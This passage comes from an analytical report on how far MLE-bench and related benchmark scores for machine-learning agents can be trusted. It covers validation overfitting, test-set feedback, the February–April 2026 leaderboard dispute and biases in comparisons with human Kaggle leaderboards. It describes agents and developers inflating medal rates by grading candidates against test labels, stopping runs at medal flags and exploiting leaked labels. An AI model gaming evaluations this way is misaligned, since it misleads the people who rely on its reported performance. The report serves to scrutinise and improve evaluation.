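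*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks and scored them all with the same program. The simplest agent kept any change that improved its validation score, however slightly, which should have made it especially prone to keeping changes that scored well by luck. Yet its average improvement on the hidden test data was 0.192 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.193 for the best of the six.

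Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power. It can already be a problem when the validation set is small enough. In an experiment from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent had the results of six models and received an error score for each method it tried. Over 34 methods, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had fitted its method to the six models, and changing splits cannot explain the result because the evaluation procedure stayed the same throughout.

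Some Kaggle competitions have little data. If a competition has 2,000 labelled rows, AIRA2's protocol leaves 200 for the search and another 200 for the final choice. With 200 rows, the score of a script with 80% accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque in which setting aside separate data for the final choice made the final models worse, because it left less data for the search. Since AIRA2 chose almost as well using the data it had searched on, the rows reserved for the final choice might be more useful for training.

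## What happens when agents or their developers see test scores?

Test-set feedback can raise an agent's grade, whereas overfitting to validation data lowers it. At least three entries on MLE-bench's leaderboard used test-set feedback. A dispute over these entries began in February 2026, and by the end of April the leaderboard had stopped taking new submissions.

### From a validity check to a steering signal

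A validity check reveals the least about the test answers. An agent could call Chan and colleagues' checker a thousand times without learning which of its predictions were right.

An agent learns more from a medal flag, which shows whether its latest submission would have won a medal. Suppose the bronze cut-off is 81% accuracy and an agent keeps writing scripts with a true accuracy of 80%. On 1,000 test rows, each script has about a 21% chance of scoring above the cut-off by luck. If the agent can have ten scripts graded and stop at the first medal, its chance of winning one rises to 91%, provided the scripts' errors are independent. Similar scripts make many of the same errors, so the real increase would be smaller. The flag also prevents an agent from replacing a medal-winning script with a worse one, as AIDE did in its 100-hour runs.

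An exact score after each attempt also shows the agent how far it is from a medal and which of two failed scripts came closer. A search program can use that score to decide which scripts to develop. This reveals no extra information, but it ensures that every score affects the search, whereas a language model that only sees the score in its output might ignore it.

Counting the different sequences of answers an agent could receive gives a rough measure of how much each kind of feedback can reveal. The figures below are for 100 attempts on 1,000 test rows.

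| Feedback from the test labels | Possible sequences of answers | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity check only | 1 | Fix the file's format |
| Medal flag that ends the run | 101 | Stop at a lucky or good script |
| Accuracy after each attempt | Up to about 10^300 | Compare scripts and pick the best |
| Accuracy that steers the search | Up to about 10^300 | Build every new script on test-set winners |

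### One attempt or eight

Experimenters can also use test labels to choose the winner after the runs have finished, as in o1-preview's rise from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. To estimate the second figure, Chan and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each competition. If *c* of *n* runs won a medal, the chance that a random selection of *k* runs includes at least one winner is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

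and they averaged this over the 75 competitions. An agent that won a medal in two of its 16 runs would get 12.5% for that competition with one attempt and 77% with eight.

If every attempt at every competition had the same independent 16.9% chance of winning a medal, eight attempts would have produced at least one medal in about 77% of competitions. The actual figure was less than half that because the agent won medals repeatedly in some competitions and hardly ever in others, where more attempts gained little.

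The 34.1% fairly measures whether the model can produce medal-level work at least once in eight tries. A safety team might reasonably want to know this, especially if a user could recognise the good attempt, as a programmer can by running software tests. But the figure is too high as an estimate of what someone would get by running the agent eight times and choosing one result without the test labels. To estimate that, the experimenter should let the agent choose among the eight by validation score and grade only its choice. An agent that nominated two files before seeing either test score would have the same advantage as a human team on Kaggle.

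*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that the agent of that name won a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 competitions (72%). It presents this figure as descriptive and calculates the medal rate separately for each run. It also gives the cost of each run up to its first medal. That understates what a user would pay, because an agent without the test labels can't detect when it has reached a medal and keeps running.

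### Late submissions and leaked labels

Kaggle accepts late submissions to many of its finished competitions. They don't count towards the ranking, but they normally receive a private score as well as a public one. A developer can therefore use the private leaderboard for feedback after the deadline, just as competitors used the public one before it. Late submission isn't always available, though. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai/mle-bench issues and pull requests* lists a 2024 complaint from an MLE-bench user who found the button greyed out for a contest on detecting insults.

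A single late submission can be useful because it grades an agent on the same rows as the human competitors. Repeated late submissions turn those rows into a validation set. The risk is limited for MLE-bench because most of its test sets contain different rows from Kaggle's. A developer could still learn from a late score which method suits a competition, and in the few cases where MLE-bench kept the original test set, the score would be direct feedback on that test set.

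Some of MLE-bench's data reveals test labels even if an agent never sees a score. OpenAI lists four competitions, on gesture recognition, smartphone positioning, kidney images and requests for free pizza, in which the supplied data leaks test labels or makes a near-perfect score trivial. OpenAI says the pizza competition should be dropped, but it has postponed all fixes to a second version of the benchmark to keep existing results valid. Until then, it asks teams to keep counting the affected competitions. Undeserved medals in all four would add 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate. The pizza competition is also among the 22 easiest, which many teams use as a cheaper test, and an undeserved medal in it would add 4.5 points to the medal rate on that set.

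*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, published in November 2026, tested agents on ten MLE-bench competitions, including the pizza one, with the data unmodified, so the leak was still present. Nothing suggests that the agents exploited it. The paper avoided a different kind of bias by choosing the ten competitions for their variety before the final tests, without looking at which agent set-ups ranked highest on them.

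### The dispute over the MLE-bench leaderboard

MLE-bench's leaderboard is a table in the benchmark's GitHub repository. Teams grade their own agents and then open a pull request to add their results. They don't have to publish their code.

The dispute started with two agent entries from February 2026, Disarray with a medal rate of 77.78% and LoongFlow with 62.66%. The best entries with no reported leak had 61.33%.

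In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (2026), the GitHub user hundredwz submitted LoongFlow's results and linked to its code. Another user, AtrixTang, read the code and objected that it graded every candidate program against the test answers. According to AtrixTang, LoongFlow then used that score as its fitness, which an evolutionary search uses to decide which programs to build on. AtrixTang also said that the team had acknowledged this in an earlier thread. AtrixTang wanted a separate "Oracle / Skyline" track for such entries.

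AtrixTang also argued that this feedback makes overfitting impossible, because the search discards anything that fails on the test set. More accurately, the search overfits to the test set instead, and the final grade can't detect it.

A third user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could check whether teams with unpublished code had done the same, and suggested labeling each entry's use of feedback. The LoongFlow team did not reply to the objection in that thread. Joe Needham, who maintains the repository, answered that teams did not have to provide source code or full details of their methods, and accepted the entry on February 20.

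OpenAI then marked both Disarray and LoongFlow in a column headed "Known Leakage". According to the footnote, a tick means the team itself had noted its agent's use of leaked test labels, so a blank meant only that a team had not reported any. In March, the maintainers moved the two entries to a separate table of additional submissions. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, a trade article favourable to the Chinese company Baidu, dates the change to March 23. It describes Disarray's feedback as binary, which would mean a yes-or-no signal instead of a score. Disarray's team had reported the feedback when it submitted its results but had not published code that could confirm how the agent used it.

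Within days, another GitHub user posted a review of the published code and papers behind the main table and argued that the separation was inconsistent. The review made two specific allegations:

- **Famou-Agent**, from Baidu, held first place with 64.44%, along with two lower entries. The reviewer said that all three linked to one repository, whose only MLE-bench evaluator graded candidates on the test set. It squeezed the test score into a number between 0 and 1, then added 1 for a bronze medal, 2 for silver or 3 for gold. Under that formula, any medal winner would outrank every script without a medal.
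- **KAPSO**, from a company called Leeroo, had a medal rate of 50.67%. The reviewer said that its code graded every valid submission on the test set and stopped the run once one reached a medal.

The Famou-Agent team said in its pull request that its feedback came "solely from an independently partitioned validation set". The reviewer replied that the repository contained no code for validation scoring, and that someone had cleared its contents on March 15, after the concerns about test-set feedback arose. Machine Heart repeated the team's position that the 64.44% result used no private feedback.

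The published evaluator is good evidence of what that code did, but weaker evidence of how the team produced its top score. A member of a rival team pointed out that the link led to version 1 of the agent, while the 64.44% and 59.56% entries came from version 2. The allegation therefore applies most directly to the oldest entry, which scored 43.56%. No published code confirms or refutes the allegation for version 2.

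There was less to dispute about KAPSO, because Leeroo's paper openly states that a run stops early once the grading library awards any medal.

The reviewer found complete code for only 15 of the 28 entries on the main table, partial material for eight and nothing for five. The reviewer argued from this that separating entries punished teams for being open, and that a single table listing each entry's feedback, hardware and outside knowledge would be fairer. AtrixTang had answered a similar proposal by saying that disclosing a method does not make it valid. Both have a point, since labelling entries doesn't make their scores comparable, but a separate table based on what teams admit will mostly contain the teams that are open about their methods.

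Even a validity check can be hard to verify. In the pull request *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung, a representative of the company Dalpha, said that its Cobra Agent chose submissions by internal cross-validation alone. A reader of the sample code noticed that the agent's validity check ran the full grading command, which prints the score and the medal thresholds. The agent called this check from fewer than five to more than 20 times per run. BenMyoung replied that the surrounding code discarded the command's output and gave the agent only "valid" or "invalid". Outsiders could not confirm this because the code that handled the output was not public.

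BenMyoung added that Dalpha had logged the output and found it useful for debugging early in development. The developers may therefore have seen test results even if the agent never did.

On April 24, the maintainers paused new submissions while they worked on a new process. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that the aim was fair and comparable results, and that one reason was concern about agents drawing on knowledge of the competitions used to test them. In October, submissions were still described as paused.

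Teams kept posting results anyway. In May, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) reported that an agent called Orze had won medals in 20 of the 22 easiest competitions in a single run. The submission declared that the agent had received no signals from the test set. But it replaced one of OpenAI's 22 competitions, on New York taxi fares, with Spaceship Titanic, where Orze had won gold. Warlockee explained that the grader had awarded no medal for taxi fares because it had the scores the wrong way round. On OpenAI's list, with no medal for taxi fares, the result would be 19 out of 22, or 86.4%. The agent may well have seen no test scores, but its developers had seen the grades when they decided which competitions to count.

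### How many points did the feedback add?

The record shows that LoongFlow, Disarray and KAPSO used test-set feedback. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because nobody has published results for the same agents without it. Comparing them with other entries doesn't help much:

| Agent | Easiest 22 | Middle 38 | Hardest 15 | All 75 | Reported leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% | Yes |
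| LoongFlow | 77.3% | 63.2% | 40.0% | 62.7% | Yes |
| MLEvolve | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% | No |
| PiEvolve | 80.3% | 58.8% | 40.0% | 61.3% | No |

LoongFlow used test scores throughout its search but scored only slightly higher than MLEvolve and PiEvolve. It ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model than the Gemini 3 Pro that the other two mainly used, so the feedback may have made up for a weaker model. Disarray scored 16 points higher than those two overall and 29 points higher than MLEvolve on the hardest competitions, but it combined four language models, which could account for some or all of its lead.

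The best available estimate of the benefit of seeing test scores is the 9 to 13 points that Toledo and colleagues gained from oracle selection, which uses test scores to choose the final script. For two of their agents, also using test scores to guide the search brought no further gain. This suggests that a medal flag could provide much of the benefit of a full score, since it can also be used to identify a winning script. The gain should be smaller for agents with reliable validation scores, such as AIRA2.

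The effect also depends on how close together the human competitors' scores were. OpenAI lists three competitions where the top score is very close to the median. In these, choosing the luckiest of several similar scripts could turn an ordinary result into a medal.

### Two years on the same 75 competitions

Developers can also overfit MLE-bench gradually by tuning successive versions of an agent on its 75 competitions. They could tune on the seven development competitions instead, but those are too few to guide much work. With one attempt at each, one extra medal raises the medal rate by 14 percentage points, so a developer couldn't detect a five-point improvement.

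Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026), in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search*, give the clearest account of developers using test scores to guide their work. Their system won medals in 19 of the 22 easiest competitions. They say that they could see its grades between rounds of development and that the grades influenced their later engineering. One part of the software handles the competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs as a special case. They report the result as what their campaign achieved and warn against reading it as the success rate of an agent working without such feedback.

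They also reported three confirmations of each result, and all three produced medals in the same 19 competitions. Some of these confirmations graded the same file again, so the 57 medal-winning records contained only 46 different files. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform if it started afresh.

Other evidence is less direct. BenMyoung described Cobra Agent as a combination of Dalpha's existing modules "tuned for the MLE-Bench setting". Toledo and colleagues compared several search methods on the 22 easiest competitions and reported the best combination's score on those same competitions. This is normal research practice, and they published the weaker combinations' scores too, but choosing the winner this way still makes its score slightly too high. Jin and colleagues warn that some agents use libraries of advice built from Kaggle material, and that the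 libraries' makers typically don't say whether they excluded the benchmark's competitions.

Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of an agent, and each measured medal rate has a standard error of one point, which is typical of the leading entries. The highest-scoring version will look about two points better than it is. Running that version again would remove this part of the inflation, but not the effect of prompts, model choices or special routes that suit only these 75 competitions. Only new competitions can measure that effect. Luck between runs is far too small to explain the rise in the best medal rate from 17% to over 60%.

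The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest for programs that solve visual puzzles, scored entries on the same 100 private tasks in four competitions between 2020 and 2024. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), their report on the last of these, estimates that participants had received about 10,000 scores and calls this a significant risk of overfitting. Teams could not see the tasks, but they could change their programs, see whether the score moved and infer something about what the tasks required. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper introducing the replacement puzzles, warns that gains on the old leaderboard might reflect adaptation to those 100 tasks. Neither paper measures how much of the gains came from such adaptation.

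MLE-bench may have a similar number of published grades. One reader, discussing Dalpha's results, counted 190 across all agents for a single competition, in which agents put the cells of a code notebook in order. If the other 74 competitions have about as many, the total is around 14,000, not counting unpublished grades. These are spread over 75 test sets, so each set has been used far less than ARC's 100 tasks. But developers testing agents on MLE-bench have the test labels on their own machines and can grade as often as they like, whereas ARC's participants had to go through the organisers.

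The ARC Prize's organisers responded by splitting the hidden tasks, as Kaggle splits its test sets. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the new version uses 120 tasks for scores during a competition and another 120 for the final result. The report still identifies some risk of leakage from the first group, because the organisers have used those tasks to test commercial models over the internet.

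## Do human leaderboards set the bar too high or too low?

The people who earned the scores on Kaggle's private leaderboards had months, teammates, shared code and public scores, while today's agents have a day but use software that many of those people could not have had. Some of these differences inflate an agent's medal rate and others deflate it, and the sizes of only a few are known.

### Public overfitting and the private bar

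Public overfitting does not raise private cut-offs, because a team that fits its model to quirks of the public rows gains nothing on the private ones. An agent on MLE-bench therefore does not have to match scores inflated by months of public feedback.

However, overfitting can also lower the bar by affecting which entries teams choose. HeroX's *SETI Breakthrough Listen* reproduces the official rules of one of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, a search for signs of alien technology in telescope data. Those rules let each team select at most two entries for the final ranking, and Kaggle counts the one with the better private score.

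Suppose a team has three models:

| Model | Public accuracy | Private accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| B | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| C | 90.6% | 90.5% |

If the team trusts the public leaderboard, it selects A and B and finishes with 90.2%. An agent with 90.3% would beat it, even though the team had a better model. The team's mistake therefore inflates the agent's result. The team could have protected itself by using one of its two choices for the model that scored best on its own validation data.

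One team's mistake barely affects a medal cut-off. When Luboš Motl's team fell from first to eighth in the Higgs contest, the bronze cut-off was far below both places and did not move. A cut-off drops noticeably only if many teams near it choose badly. This probably happened in the M5 sales contest, where many leading teams trusted the same multipliers. But M5 is not part of MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues selected only competitions whose training and test data came from the same distribution, which makes such a widespread failure less likely.

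*KohakuRAG* (2026) describes a question-answering system that came first on both the public and private leaderboards of its competition. It reports that the top ten public teams' scores fell by 0.032 on average when the private scores appeared, compared with 0.011 for all teams, and that one of the ten dropped 12 places. Some of the extra loss is the ordinary winner's curse. These figures also don't show how much better the leaders' unselected entries were, which matters most for agents.

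Agents also choose their final submissions badly. In Toledo and colleagues' experiments, perfect selection would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points, so an agent may well lose more from its own poor choices than it gains from the humans'.

### What public scores taught human teams

Public scores also gave teams information that improved their private results. Agents on MLE-bench cannot get this information because the checker returns no score, so their results are lower than they would be with it.

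The benefit is modest when all the data come from one source, because the public rows then serve only as extra validation data. Blum and Hardt's photo-quality contest had 3,600 public rows. A team with 10,000 validation rows of its own could judge a model on both sets, which would reduce the noise in its estimate by about 14%.

Public scores are more useful when the test data differ from the training data. *Vasculature segmentation in 3D hierarchical phase-contrast tomography images of human kidneys* describes a Kaggle contest on tracing blood vessels in kidney scans. Competitors saw only three sample slices from each test set, so they had to rely on the public leaderboard for validation.

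A team can also work out the public labels and train on them, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues pointed out. In Kaggle's lung cancer contest, the public test set had only 198 patients and the leaderboard showed scores to five digits. With scores that precise, a competitor can work out several labels at once by giving each of a few patients a different predicted probability, so that each combination of true labels produces a different score. According to *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*, one participant recovered every public label and shared the method, and several others used it to get perfect public scores. It is unclear whether the extra labels improved anyone's final result. The same paper reports that two of the final top ten models had done worse than random guessing on the public patients.

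### Shared notebooks

Human competitors could also learn from each other. The SETI rules banned private code sharing between teams but allowed anyone to publish code on Kaggle for everyone to use. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied ten MLE-bench competitions and found between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks with valid scores for each.

A newcomer to a competition could copy a strong public notebook, change a setting and submit the result. MLE-bench's rules forbid agents from doing this, and Chan and colleagues disqualify and review any submission whose code is more than 60% similar to one of the competition's top 50 notebooks. Copying raises human scores, especially in the middle of the field, so agents rank lower against them. Agents may still benefit indirectly if their language models were trained on the notebooks.

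Bhushan and colleagues found that agents' solutions were more novel than notebooks that had reached medal level after the competitions ended, but scored lower. This would be expected if people do well by building on methods that others have already tested. The evidence is weak, though, because the agents had at most ten successful attempts in eight hours, while the notebooks' creators could use everything the community had learned.

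### Casual entrants

A Kaggle field also includes people who submit once or twice and leave, and their presence makes an agent's percentile rank look better. Suppose 2,000 teams enter a competition and half of them are casual entrants whom any sensible model would beat. An agent that beats 60% of the serious teams would then rank at the 80th percentile.

Casual entrants can also make medals easier to win. In that field of 2,000, bronze goes to the top 200 teams, which is the top 20% of the serious teams. If only the 1,000 serious teams had entered, bronze would have gone to 100 of them. But in a field of 250 to 999 teams, bronze goes to the top 100, so casual entrants do not lower the bar unless they push the field past 1,000.

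The kidney contest attracted 1,401 people in 1,149 teams, including 204 people who had never entered a Kaggle competition before. Only five of these newcomers, or 2.5%, finished in the top 100, compared with about 9% of all teams. This is only a rough guide to how casual entrants perform, because newcomers are not necessarily casual and the contest had 500 public notebooks to help beginners.

The meaning of a leaderboard rank depends on who entered the competition. *The FM Agent* (2025) suggests that its agent can outdo most human machine learning researchers on some complex tasks, citing its medals and the fact that it beat the median human entry in 51.56% of MLE-bench's competitions. But Kaggle entrants are not a sample of researchers, and some of the researchers among them may have spent only an evening on the problem.

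### Months of work and a day of computing

People often had weeks or months for a competition, and the SETI rules allowed teams of up to five. An MLE-bench agent normally has 24 hours, which lowers its result, but more time has helped agents only moderately. When given three to four times as long, GPT-4o and AIRA2 each raised their medal rate by about three percentage points.

The handicap is smaller than the difference in calendar time suggests, because agents write and test code much faster than people. The kidney contest received 32,391 submissions, about 28 per team, while AIDE can try up to 500 scripts in a day. These numbers are not directly comparable, because people test many models without submitting them.

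Hardware probably mattered little for the early agents. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a graphics processor, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-processor attempts and found no attempt to use the second processor. This result may not apply to later agents, which can make better use of extra hardware.

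A benchmark can avoid the mismatch by recruiting its own human competitors. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours and graded them the same way as its agent. The agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks. But the people could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, so the results don't show how the agent compares with people working without AI. Two people per task are also too few to show what a typical expert would achieve.

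### Newer tools

Agents can use methods that did not exist when many of the human competitors entered. For example, MLE-bench includes two contests from 2013, one on recognising bird sounds and the other on whale sounds. People often turn recordings into images and then apply an image model, but competitors in 2013 could not use EfficientNet, which Google introduced in 2019. Bönisch and Losaria found that EfficientNet became one of the tools most often mentioned in write-ups of Kaggle solutions.

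Comparing agents with past competitors inflates the agents' results, perhaps greatly in the oldest competitions. An agent that downloads a pretrained model and adapts it to the task may beat people who had to design their features by hand. Adapting a pretrained model is a useful ability, but beating those people this way does not show that the agent is a better engineer than they were.

On MLE-bench, o1-preview won an average of seven gold medals, two more than Kaggle requires for its Grandmaster title, but Chan and colleagues cautioned that the agent often had newer technology than the original competitors. Their agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. Newer tools could explain this pattern, but later competitions were often harder, and language models may have been trained on more text about the older ones. Limiting an agent to the software and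 pretrained models available before each deadline could help separate these explanations, although its language model would still have been trained on text about later methods.

### Crowded leaderboards

In some competitions, a tiny improvement in score takes an entry from the middle of the field to a gold medal. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) lists the human scores for two very different examples:

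| Competition | Median | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting insults in online comments | 0.778 | 0.791 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| Tabular Playground, December 2021 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.956 |

In the second competition, the median and the gold cut-off are only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy apart, and the three medal cut-offs are identical to three decimal places. MLE-bench's usual rule of holding out a tenth of the training data would give it about 400,000 test rows. With that many rows, luck changes a score by only about 0.03 points, so a model of median quality would almost never win a medal by luck. But a real advantage of 0.3 points, which would hardly matter in practice, counts as much towards the medal rate as a major breakthrough in another competition, and a model without that advantage may be just as useful but win no medal.

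Crowding can therefore inflate or deflate an agent's result. Percentile rank does not solve this problem, because the same 0.3 points also move an agent past a large share of the competitors.

*MLE-World* (2026), a study of predicting the results of machine learning experiments, notes that the insults competition's leaderboard has only 50 teams. A team can therefore win bronze by finishing 20th, just five places above the middle of the field, and gold by finishing fifth. In a competition with 1,000 teams, the last bronze goes to the team in 100th place, 400 places above the middle.

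In *MLE-World*'s own experiments on 17 competitions, this small one produced more than half of all gold medals. Twelve competitions produced no golds, and nine of those produced no medals at all. The paper uses percentile rank as its main measure because progress in those nine would not change the medal rate.

### Luck at the medal cut-off

Luck with the private rows moves the cut-off itself. Suppose 1,000 teams have true accuracies that average 90% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the scores were free of luck, the top 10% would start at

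90 + 1.28 × 0.3 = 90.38%.

Now let luck add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points to every score. The measured scores are more spread out than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36 points, and the cut-off rises to

90 + 1.28 × 0.36 = 90.46%.

An agent with a true accuracy of *a* is subject to the same noise, so its chance of a medal is

1 − Φ((90.46 − *a*) / 0.2),

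where Φ is the same normal probability as in the majority-vote formula. Noise of 0.2 points corresponds to about 22,500 test rows if each row's outcome is independent. The last column repeats the calculation with a tenth as many rows, which increases the noise to 0.63 points and the cut-off to 90.90%.

| Agent's true accuracy | Medal without luck | Chance with 0.2 points of noise | Chance with 0.63 points of noise |
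|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0% | Never | 1% | 8% |
| 90.2% | Never | 10% | 14% |
| 90.38% | Exactly at the cut-off | 35% | 21% |
| 90.6% | Always | 75% | 32% |
| 90.8% | Always | 95% | 44% |

The same noise deflates the results of strong agents and inflates those of weaker ones. These errors may not cancel out across a benchmark. If an agent's true accuracy is 90.6% in half of the competitions and 90.2% in the other half, it deserves a medal rate of 50%, but with 0.2 points of noise it would average about 42%. Adding more competitions of the same kind would make that figure more precise but no closer to 50%.

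The percentile rank is also biased, but it changes less abruptly. The agent at 90.38% is truly better than 90% of the teams, but on average it would beat only about 82% of their measured scores.

Human teams that choose two final entries get more chances at a lucky score than an agent that submits one file. If each team in the example selected two equally good models with independent luck and Kaggle counted the better score, the cut-off would rise to about 90.55%. The 90.38% agent's chance of a medal would drop from 35% to 20%. In practice, a team's two entries usually make many of the same mistakes, so the drop would be smaller.

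The example includes only luck that competitors do not share. Blum and Hardt compared the public and private scores of the top 50 entries in the photo-quality contest and found that when one entry did better on the private rows, most of the others did too. This shared luck leaves the human ranking unchanged, but it affects an agent's place if the agent's test rows differ from the humans', as they usually do on MLE-bench.

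Several studies have measured luck in real competitions. In most of the medical contests that Varoquaux and Cheplygina studied, noise exceeded the gap between the winner and the top-10% mark, the cutoff for a bronze medal in a large field. *Classifier uncertainty* simulated thousands of possible leaderboards for a cell-image classification contest with about 15,000 private test images, based on the uncertainty in each team's accuracy. The winner had a 93% chance of truly being the best, but the order was uncertain from fourth place down. The simulation treated each team's luck as independent, which probably exaggerates the uncertainty.

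A medal in MLE-bench's brain tumour competition is weak evidence of skill. Human scores there were close to random, and MLE-bench's usual rule, applied to the 585 training cases, gives a test set of about 59 patients. Random guesses average 0.5 on the competition's metric, ROC AUC. But on a test set that small, if half of the patients have the feature being predicted, a random guesser would score above 0.58 about one time in seven.

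### Direction and size of each effect

These effects cannot simply be added up, because some change the medal cut-off, some change the percentile rank, and several have no published estimate. Newer tools probably inflate agents' results the most in the oldest competitions. In recent competitions with many shared notebooks, the bar may be too high for an agent that works alone for a day.

| Difference | Effect on the agent's result | Likely size | Has anyone measured it? |
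|---|---|---|---|
| People chose final entries by overfitted public scores | Inflates | Small unless many teams near the cut-off chose badly | Only the drop from public to private scores |
| People learned from public scores | Deflates | Small if training and test data match, larger if they differ | No |
| People could select two final entries | Deflates if the agent submits one | Up to several points of medal rate | Partly: counting the best of an agent's top three scripts added about 10 points |
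| People shared notebooks | Deflates | Probably largest near the median | No |
| Casual entrants | Inflates | 20 percentile points in the example where half the field is casual | No |
| Months of work instead of 24 hours | Deflates | About 3 points of medal rate for three to four times as long | Yes, by giving agents more time |
| Agents have newer tools | Inflates | Possibly large in old competitions | Only medals by competition date, which have other explanations |
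| Crowded leaderboards | Either | From the median to gold for 0.3 points of accuracy | The cut-offs are known, but not the effect on medal rates |
| Luck at the cut-off | Deflates strong agents, inflates weak ones | From 50% to 42% in the example | In some Kaggle contests, but not across MLE-bench |

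## Do agents' scores hold up on new competitions and on research tasks?

For most competitions, MLE-bench scores agents on a new test set split from Kaggle's public training data, then ranks them against human scores on the original private leaderboard test set. If the new test set is easier or harder than the original, the agent's rank will be wrong even if nobody has reused any scoring data.

### Re-cut test sets

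Chan and colleagues used sample submissions to compare the old and new test sets. This is a weak check because sample submissions usually contain the same placeholder answer for every row. Under ROC AUC, such a file scores 0.5 on any test set. Under accuracy, its score depends on how common the placeholder answer is, not on how hard the rows are for a real model. Chan and colleagues also report that "gold" submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboards.

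A small difference in test-set difficulty can greatly change an agent's rank. Suppose 1,000 teams have private scores that average 90% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and an agent's model would score exactly 90% on Kaggle's private rows, in the middle of the field. If the re-cut rows are half a point easier, the model scores 90.5% and beats about 95% of the teams. If they are half a point harder, it beats about 5%. With 1,000 re-cut rows, chance alone would move the score by at least half a point in either direction about 60% of the time. Running the agent again would not help, because it would face the same rows. Differences in difficulty should partly cancel out over 75 competitions, but they can't cancel out within a single competition.

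Some of the re-split test sets are very small. A contest on outlining structures in kidney images came with eight labelled samples, so Chan and colleagues kept three for testing and left the agent five for training. By their stated ratios, the test set for cleaning up scanned documents has about 29 examples, and the one for recognising bird sounds has about 64.

Other re-cut test sets change the task slightly. In a contest run by the clothing company H&M, people predicted what customers would buy in the week after the training data ended. Agents are ranked against those people but predict the last week of that data instead. In one of the whale-sound contests, people had four days of labelled recordings, but agents train on two of those days and are tested on the other two.

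### The same agents on Kaggle's own test sets

Researchers can use late submissions to Kaggle to check how much re-cutting the test sets matters. Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, compared medal rates on MLE-bench's re-cut test sets with those on Kaggle. They used competitions that still accept late submissions, drawn from the 22 easiest, and ran each agent once.

| Agent | Language model | Medal rate on Kaggle | Medal rate on re-cut test sets | Medal on both |
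|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master | DeepSeek R1 | 13% | 27% | 7% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 13% | 27% | 7% |
| MLE-STAR | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 20% | 7% |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 7% | 20% | 0% |
| R&D-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 13% | 0% |
| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 13% | 0% |

Every agent did worse on Kaggle, and most lost at least half of their medals. The percentages are consistent with 15 competitions, which would mean agents won 18 medals on the re-cut test sets and nine on Kaggle. The same agent won a medal in the same competition on both in only three cases. Another 15 medals were won only on the re-cut test sets and six only on Kaggle, so agents seem to have missed some medals because of the re-cut test sets, as well as winning some they didn't deserve.

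The result is worrying, but the experiment was small. All six agents attempted the same competitions, so a few unusually easy test sets could have helped several of them at once. With a single run each, it is also hard to separate the effect of the rows from luck. Kulibaba and colleagues did not include their own agent in the comparison, and they used the result to argue for a benchmark they had designed.

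The loss may also be specific to weak agents. Smaller test sets make scores noisier and, as in the earlier example of luck at the medal cut-off, noise raises the medal rates of agents that usually miss a medal and lowers the rates of those that usually win one. This table therefore doesn't justify halving the medal rates of the best 2026 agents.

Kulibaba and colleagues also tested agents on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, chosen so that the agents would have nearly the same software as the human competitors. No agent won a medal. The best agent, their own, beat 14% of the human competitors. The agents' lack of newer tools could explain part of this result, but these competitions also had large prizes and strong competitors, and each agent had only six hours. Most of the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind the models of late 2026.

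A more recent agent did much better against Kaggle's own leaderboards, although on older and simpler competitions. In *AgentGA*, Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026) tested it on the 16 tabular competitions where AIDE had originally beaten 51% of human competitors. Their system launches a series of new agents, most of which start with an earlier agent's files. It scores each solution on five fixed splits of the training data and never contacts Kaggle during the search. Tan and colleagues submitted the chosen solutions only after every run had finished.

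AgentGA beat 71.1% of human teams on average. AIDE, using the same language model but much less compute, beat 57.6%. AutoGluon, a standard program that tunes and combines models without a language model, beat 57.9%. A percentile rank in the high fifties on these competitions is therefore weak evidence of skill at machine learning engineering.

AgentGA beat between 26% and 99% of teams, depending on the competition. All 16 competitions had more than 1,000 teams, so a bronze medal under MLE-bench's rules would require a place in the top 10%, which AgentGA reached in four of them. Tan and colleagues' main text refers to Kaggle's "official leaderboard" without specifying whether it was public or private. This matters mainly for the human competitors' scores, because they could have tuned their entries to the public leaderboard, while the agent had seen neither.

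### Better validation scores, worse ranks

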